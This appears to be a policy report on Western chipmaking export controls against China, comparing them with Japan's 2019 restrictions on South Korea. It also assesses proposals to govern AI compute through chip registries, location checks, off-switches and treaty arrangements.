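SMIC makes its 7-nanometre processors without EUV. Its immersion DUV machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, have a theoretical limit of lines about 36 nanometres wide. A 7-nanometre chip needs lines roughly 15 to 20 nanometres wide. The "7 nanometres" is a trade label and does not measure anything on the chip.

To get finer lines, the factory uses multipatterning. In one common version, it prints lines at twice the spacing it wants and deposits a thin film over them. It etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, then removes the line. Two thin walls remain in place of each line, so the pattern is twice as dense. Repeating the cycle makes it four times as dense.

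Multipatterning moves much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. But every added step takes time and ruins some chips. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose about a quarter of its output. The factory also needs more machines of every kind to process the same number of wafers, which is one reason SMIC's advanced capacity is scarce.

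The DUV machines themselves are still foreign-made, and foreign companies do much of the upkeep. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and change parts, and that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without those staff. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also predicts that China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without foreign servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict.

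ChinaTalk is less sure that production would stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might provide a substitute. Chinese chipmakers have also stocked up. Allen cites July 2024 remarks by the heads of ASML and ASM International that Chinese customers were still working through the machines and spare parts they had bought early. A ban on servicing would therefore probably reduce China's output of advanced chips gradually, and outsiders cannot say by how much.

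### Would China have got here anyway?

Allen thinks the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms, and that no change in allied policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign machines. His evidence includes research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers. That spending grew very fast both before and after the United States restricted machine sales, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up.

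Allen also argues that unrestricted sales would have taught Chinese firms a great deal. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese customers, helped them plan factories and sometimes did contract research for them. Chinese toolmakers could legally buy American components and advice. He compares this with electric cars, where the United States applied no controls and Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai. Local suppliers now provide more than 95% of the parts used there, and many of Tesla's early Chinese employees have moved to its rivals. CNAS likewise answers allies who fear that controls will spur China on by arguing that Chinese engineers also learn from working with imported machines.

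Shivakumar and colleagues emphasise demand. A government can subsidise a toolmaker for years without making it competitive if no serious factory uses its machines. In their account, the controls succeeded where decades of industrial policy had failed because they gave chipmakers a commercial reason to work with local suppliers. The YMTC campaign and the doubling of the Chinese share since 2021 fit this account well. American Affairs (2026) goes further, declaring an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment, although Tom's Hardware still puts China about a decade behind the West.

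Other causes could explain part of the doubling. 이 attributes some of the recent demand for Chinese machines to a worldwide shortage of equipment, since a chipmaker facing a long wait for a foreign machine has reason to try a local one even if it is free to import. China also missed its own targets. Chinese immersion DUV machines arrived about a year and a half after the 2015 deadline, and domestic chips met about 30% of Chinese demand in 2025, against a target of 70%. The targets were ambitious, so missing them does not prove that controls slowed China down, but it gives little support to the idea that controls pushed China ahead of schedule.

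After the United States loosened a control in December 2025 by approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government encouraged firms to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary, and it reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips. Beijing is now protecting its chipmakers from foreign competition. This is evidence against the idea that selling China more chips would weaken its drive for self-sufficiency, but it does not show that the drive would have been as strong if the controls had never begun.

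The two accounts are compatible if the timing and strictness of controls matter. Allen suggests that the measures of 2018 to 2020 alarmed the Chinese government and its chipmakers while leaving them free to buy foreign parts and expertise, which is the worst combination for the countries imposing controls. The broader rules of 2022 and 2023 added less to China's determination, which was already high, and cut off more of its access to those parts and expertise. By this reasoning, announcing a control long before all the suppliers apply it is a serious mistake, because it gives buyers both a warning and time to stockpile.

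For now, China is losing more AI compute from the controls than it gains from domestic substitutes. Its processor makers have customers and designs but lack advanced production lines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), both of which depend on goods the allies restrict. This could reverse once Chinese lithography and memory improve.

### What evidence would separate the two accounts

The most useful data would be annual purchases by individual Chinese factories, broken down by type of machine and supplier's country. Economists could then compare factories that the United States had restricted with similar ones it had not, much as Makioka and Zhang compared restricted and unrestricted trade after 2019. YMTC and CXMT would suit this comparison because both are large, state-backed memory makers, but the United States put YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022 and has not listed CXMT. If controls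 drive substitution, the Chinese-made share of YMTC's machine purchases should have risen much faster than CXMT's from that date.

YMTC is aiming for 70% domestic machines (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*), though its most advanced flash memory still depends on foreign ones. Comparing YMTC with CXMT would need care, because YMTC began its campaign before it was listed and because flash memory relies heavily on etching and deposition, while CXMT's working memory needs finer printing.

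Spending figures alone would not show whether orders lead to good products. In the current statistics, a Chinese machine would count as a success even if a factory bought it to satisfy officials and left it idle. Researchers would also need to know which steps Chinese machines perform, how often they break down, and what share of the chips work.

### How China's position differs from South Korea's

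South Korea largely replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about three years but made much less progress with photoresist. China's situation resembles South Korea's in some ways but is the opposite in several others.

| Condition | South Korea after 2019 | China after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Other foreign sources | Several, and Japan kept selling under licence | Many for older machines, none for EUV machines, only unofficial ones for HBM |
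| Foreign firms building plants locally | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and DuPont expanded there | Allied rules restrict the transfer of advanced technology |
| Home market | Two large and demanding chipmakers | About 37% of world spending on chipmaking machines |
| Public money | About $5.4 billion, 2020 to 2022, for many industries | About $150 billion for chips since 2014 (an estimate) |
| Difficulty of the items | One chemical with a known purity target, two specialised materials | Nearly every step in chipmaking, including lithography |

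South Korea could turn to other countries because only Japan had restricted its supplies. China can still buy from one ally what another restricts, and it has done so. Chinese customers have asked toolmakers to ship from outside the United States, and direct American shipments fell by over 34% in 2025, to $2 billion. American firms kept some of the business by shipping from factories in Asia. Between 2020 and 2025, imports from Japan came to more than $42 billion and those from the Netherlands to about $35 billion. Silverado (2026), an American think tank, found that China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025 even as its own toolmakers grew. So far, much of China's move away from American suppliers has meant buying from other foreign sources, as when Samsung bought photoresist from Belgium.

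The most important difference between South Korea and China may be whether foreign suppliers will make restricted products locally. South Korea got locally made EUV photoresist without mastering the recipe because the Japanese firm Tokyo Ohka Kogyo makes it there. China cannot expect ASML to build EUV machines in Shanghai, and even Samsung and SK Hynix need American approval to equip their Chinese factories.

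China's advantages are size and money. Its toolmakers can sell imperfect machines to the country's many factories that make older chips, and then improve the machines. South Korean material makers, by contrast, had to satisfy Samsung or SK Hynix, whose standards are among the highest in the world. China is estimated to spend more than $12 billion a year, roughly seven times the annual budget of South Korea's special account. One toolmaker, Naura, received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021 alone. Money helps less when a product depends on many others that are equally hard to make. Soulbrain needed one plant to produce very pure hydrogen fluoride, while a Chinese rival to ASML also has to replace ASML's suppliers of optics, light sources and control systems.

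### How long allied dominance might last

Etching and cleaning machines in China resemble hydrogen fluoride in South Korea. In both cases local firms already made similar products, and buyers' reluctance to test them was a large part of what held those firms back. As with Japanese hydrogen fluoride, the lost sales probably will not return when controls ease. At the pace MIR recorded between 2021 and 2025, Chinese firms would supply half of the etching machines bought in China by about the end of 2027. The allies should not count on these machines as a chokepoint for much longer, except for the most demanding steps.

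China mostly cannot get photoresist the way South Korea did, so it has to develop the hardest products itself. Chinese customers bought roughly 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, 70% of the company's total. If Chinese firms made five in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would not reach 90 a year until 2031, even if their machines worked as well as ASML's. China's target of domestic EUV production before 2030 looks out of reach if the light source alone needs another three to five years, so EUV will probably remain an allied monopoly into the 2030s.

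China could reduce its dependence on foreign HBM sooner. CXMT already makes ordinary memory in volume and has customers waiting, so it mainly has to raise its yield, though SK Hynix and Samsung will keep moving to newer generations.

These dates are guesses, and forecasters have recently underestimated Chinese toolmakers. The allies could also lose their leverage sooner if one of them kept supplying China with older machines, parts and servicing while China developed its own.

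## Could the same allies govern AI compute more widely?

The allies could probably keep a register of new AI chips within a few years, because so few companies make and buy them. Checking how people use the chips is much harder, since most of the hardware for it is still only proposed. A limit on AI training would also need China's agreement. The 2019 dispute raises another doubt, because one ally may use its control of supplies against another. Governments have responded to supply risks by paying for chip plants in more countries, which protects them but also gives more governments a say over the supply.

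### Calls to slow AI development

Interest in wider controls grew in 2026, when people inside AI companies began to ask for a way to slow down. In July, more than 1,200 employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing the same problem as allied toolmakers selling to China, since none can risk holding back alone.

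In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against the idea. His opposition matters because Nvidia would have to build any new controls into its chips.

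In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

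Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. Chip controls could also reach companies that have made no promise, so some researchers want to use the chip supply to govern AI compute more widely.

### A treaty built on chip exports

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) models his proposal for governing AI on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that do not accept the agency's safeguards. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set safety rules and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not sell large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that broke the rules.

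He would build the agreement in stages. Chipmakers and sellers would first report every transfer to a registry, which could start with only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Suppliers would then document each handover, and auditors would make random checks. Later chips would have security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would not refuse chips to countries outside the system until the last stage.

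Today's American controls depend mostly on where a buyer is based, while Belfield's would depend on how the buyer's country regulates AI. A country that changed its rules could regain access. In principle that includes China, though he thinks American allies would more likely set up the agency without it. He also expects the threat of refusal to work because newer generations of chips soon overtake any that a country stockpiles.

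### Enforcing a limit on AI training

Other researchers want governments to be able to stop the most dangerous training altogether. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, describes a system for doing this. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and check on one another. Barnett asks governments to keep this option open, not to impose all of it now.

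Barnett focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while a few are enough to run it. If someone trains a dangerous model, governments have little hope of containing it, because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call a similar system a "Compute Pause Button". It combines limits built into the chips with tracking and legal controls, including a cap on how many chips factories may produce. They compare this to taxation, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check for cheating. The production cap would be a much greater burden on Taiwan and South Korea than the present controls, because TSMC and SK Hynix would have to turn away American customers as well as Chinese ones.

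### What governments can check now

Many of these proposals depend on technology that nobody has built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists nine of them.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company records | Billing data show who rents large numbers of chips | Ready now |
| Inspections | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Ready now |
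| Power monitoring | Heavy electricity use reveals large data centres | Ready now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Each chip has an identity number, and sellers report transfers | Near term |
| Location checks | A chip answers timed signals from known places | Near term, using software |
| Metering | A chip counts its own calculations | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Developers save snapshots of a model so that inspectors can rerun parts of its training | Needs research |
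| Off-switches | A chip stops working unless someone renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | A large training run starts only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Location checks are the most promising of the unfinished tools. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than:

distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

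If a server in Singapore gets the right answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because a bad connection also causes delay. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

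Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature, especially metering, proof of training and off-switches. He bases his ratings on his own reading of published work, so they may miss secret progress. He also rates inspections, registries and power monitoring as well suited to a treaty. Governments could start with those, which would show roughly where the chips were but not what they were computing.

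The hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably open a single chip and defeat its controls, but doing so to thousands would cost too much. Ansari therefore suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, much as IAEA inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted material.

All these proposals rest on four premises: advanced AI needs these chips, few firms can make them, the governments that host those firms will act together, and nobody else can replace those firms soon.

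### Does advanced AI need these chips?

Most people in the industry think the same allies could govern AI compute more widely. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told US senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic also calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese rivals, but its claim is consistent with how much AI companies spend on chips.

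However, the amount of compute that a given ability requires keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the low rate, and less than one at the high rate. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute and would end up monitoring small businesses and universities.

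Training may also become easier to hide. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, though these are small by current standards. He also cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an openly available language model, could in theory have avoided notice by splitting its training into 58 smaller runs.

The premise is therefore safer for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals than for one that wants to keep everybody below a dangerous level of AI capability, because better methods also help whoever has the most chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if compute stopped driving progress.

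### Can only a few firms make them?

This is the strongest of the four premises for new chips. Belfield notes that each product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by one to three companies. He estimates that about one in 400,000 chips is among the best AI chips, so the agreement would leave nearly all of the chip trade unaffected.

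But chips are harder to find than nuclear material once they leave the factory, because they emit no radiation for border guards to detect. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding old ones. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but a small share of the total can still be enough to train a frontier model. If 20 million advanced chips were in use, 1% would be 200,000, twice Barnett's upper figure for training one. He would prefer small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them.

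### Would the host governments act together?

Belfield gives several reasons to expect the chip-producing countries to help govern AI compute more widely. They have close ties to the United States, worry about China, and would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules or develop unsafe AI that could harm them.

Japan and South Korea had similar reasons to cooperate in 2019, since both were American allies and both feared North Korea, but this did not stop Japan from using its control of key chip materials against South Korea.

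Japan and South Korea's cooperation on North Korea survived the dispute, so allies can quarrel over trade and still restrain a common opponent. The greater danger may be that a member uses the joint system as leverage, as South Korea did with the GSOMIA intelligence pact. A chip registry would depend on regular reports from each member, and a government with a grievance could threaten to stop sending them. Other members could not easily replace South Korea's information on high-bandwidth memory.

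Under Belfield's agency, as under a successor to CoCom, no government could decide alone that a partner had broken the rules. But the agreement he proposes mainly covers finished AI chips and the equipment to make them. Unless it also protected supplies of materials among members, Japan could still restrict photoresist exports to other members.

The number of governments that need to agree depends on the task. A registry of new AI processors needs the agreement of little more than the United States and Taiwan, while a cap on memory production needs South Korea and the United States. A worldwide limit on training also needs China, since Chinese companies train models and make some of their own chips.

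Barnett imagines an agreement in which the United States and China each bring along their allies, and he worries that this will become harder if more countries stop aligning with either. The 2019 dispute suggests that allies' support was never automatic, since American appeals did not stop Japan.

Seeking China's agreement may also conflict with the existing export controls. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions. The Decoder saw Cold War logic in an earlier essay of his, which proposed an alliance of democracies that would use export controls. Under a joint agreement, Chinese leaders would have to open their data centres to inspectors from countries that refuse to sell them chips. Belfield responds that his proposed agreement would at least give China a way to get the restrictions loosened, which the present controls do not.

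### Will outsiders remain unable to replace them?

Even if the allies keep their EUV monopoly into the 2030s, on-chip controls would take nearly as long to become widespread. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, which then need another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be in place between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. In Ansari's scenarios, the allies lose their manufacturing advantage between about 2032 and 2036. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so a delay of a year or two could decide whether the controls arrive in time.

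The controls could also make that loss happen sooner. If a foreign government can switch off a chip, buyers have a reason to look for other suppliers, as South Korean chipmakers did after Japan imposed its licensing rule. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed compulsory location tracking for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. If Nvidia's next generation of chips had them, Huawei would gain a selling point in countries that distrust the United States.

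### Spreading production among allies

Governments that want to control AI through chips have a reason to keep chip production concentrated, while those that fear losing their supply want to spread it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends tracking AI chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile states, and making advanced chips in the United States in case of a crisis over Taiwan.

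The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea have all subsidised chip plants. South Korea's 2019 materials programme was a direct response to Japan's export controls, while the later programmes were driven more by the pandemic chip shortage and fears about Taiwan.

| Programme | Public support | Main effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $39 billion for manufacturing | TSMC makes AI processors in Arizona |
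| European Chips Act, 2023 | Aims for €43 billion, including private money | Small so far; TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is for car and industrial chips |
| Japan's support for TSMC and Rapidus | Up to 1.2 trillion yen for TSMC; about 1.7 trillion yen for Rapidus by 2025 | Rapidus, a new Japanese firm, aims to make advanced processors from 2027 |
| South Korea's 2025 package | 33 trillion won, largely in loans and infrastructure | Keeps memory and processor production at home |

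Clayton and colleagues' cost formula, explained in the section on supplier power, can show how this affects control. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, losing suppliers with a combined share s multiplies the buyer's cost by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Suppose one country makes 90% of a product and outsiders make 10%. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of halving that country's share.

| | Cost if the first country alone stops selling | Cost if all the allies stop selling |
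|---|---|---|
| One country makes 90% | 10 times | 10 times |
| Two allies make 45% each | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| One country makes 45%, outsiders make 55% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

Spreading plants among allies removes the power any one of them has over the others, which was the danger in 2019, but leaves their joint power intact. Letting production move outside the alliance removes both kinds of power. Spreading plants among allies therefore weakens control less than spreading know-how to outsiders, as long as the allies act together. If one of them refuses, the other's control is worth only 1.8.

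South Korea has developed alternatives to Japanese hydrogen fluoride, so Japan can no longer do it much harm by cutting off supplies. But a joint ban on selling the purest hydrogen fluoride to another country would now need South Korea's consent as well as Japan's.

It also matters whether a new plant adds a new chipmaker. TSMC's Arizona factory gives inspectors another site to visit and gives the US government authority over it, but it doesn't add another company that can make advanced chips. The factory still needs Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist, so the allies could stop production by withholding them. Rapidus would add a new company, but it depends on the same suppliers. Governments can't take back the knowledge of how to make the machines once engineers outside the alliance have learned it.

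Barnett recommends that governments allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept later checks on AI. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a chip plant lasts for decades and governments change every few years. A few more plants would be less of a problem for inspectors. Ansari notes that there were fewer than two dozen plants for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the number would stay manageable even if it doubled.

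### The danger of abuse

A system for denying compute to dangerous projects can also be used against political opponents, commercial rivals or an ally in a quarrel. Ansari warns that established AI firms could shape the rules to shut out competitors, that academic research could suffer, and that authoritarian governments could misuse the powers. Countries that import chips may also object to a few producers holding so much control. Belfield accepts that his proposed agreement could look as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent its conditions.

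Export controls have already interrupted access to AI. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two of its newest models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, before the government let it restore access. That case involved models rather than chips, but it shows how suddenly one government's decision can cut off AI services.

With off-switches, this power would take effect faster than any Japan had in 2019. South Korean factories could use their stocks of chemicals while they waited for licences, which took up to 90 days in the known cases. Under one design that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If licences lasted a month, a 90-day delay would leave a data centre almost useless for at least two months, even if every official intended to approve the renewal.

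Sharing control of the off-switch among several governments would help, but how much depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments host the main suppliers. If all five have to approve each renewal, any one of them can shut down a partner's data centres by delaying. If chips keep running unless three governments vote to stop them, no single government can do that, though three members could also block action against one of them that broke the rules. The second design would have protected South Korea better in 2019. No prototype of joint control exists yet. A registry without an off-switch would give governments much of the information they need, with far less power to abuse.
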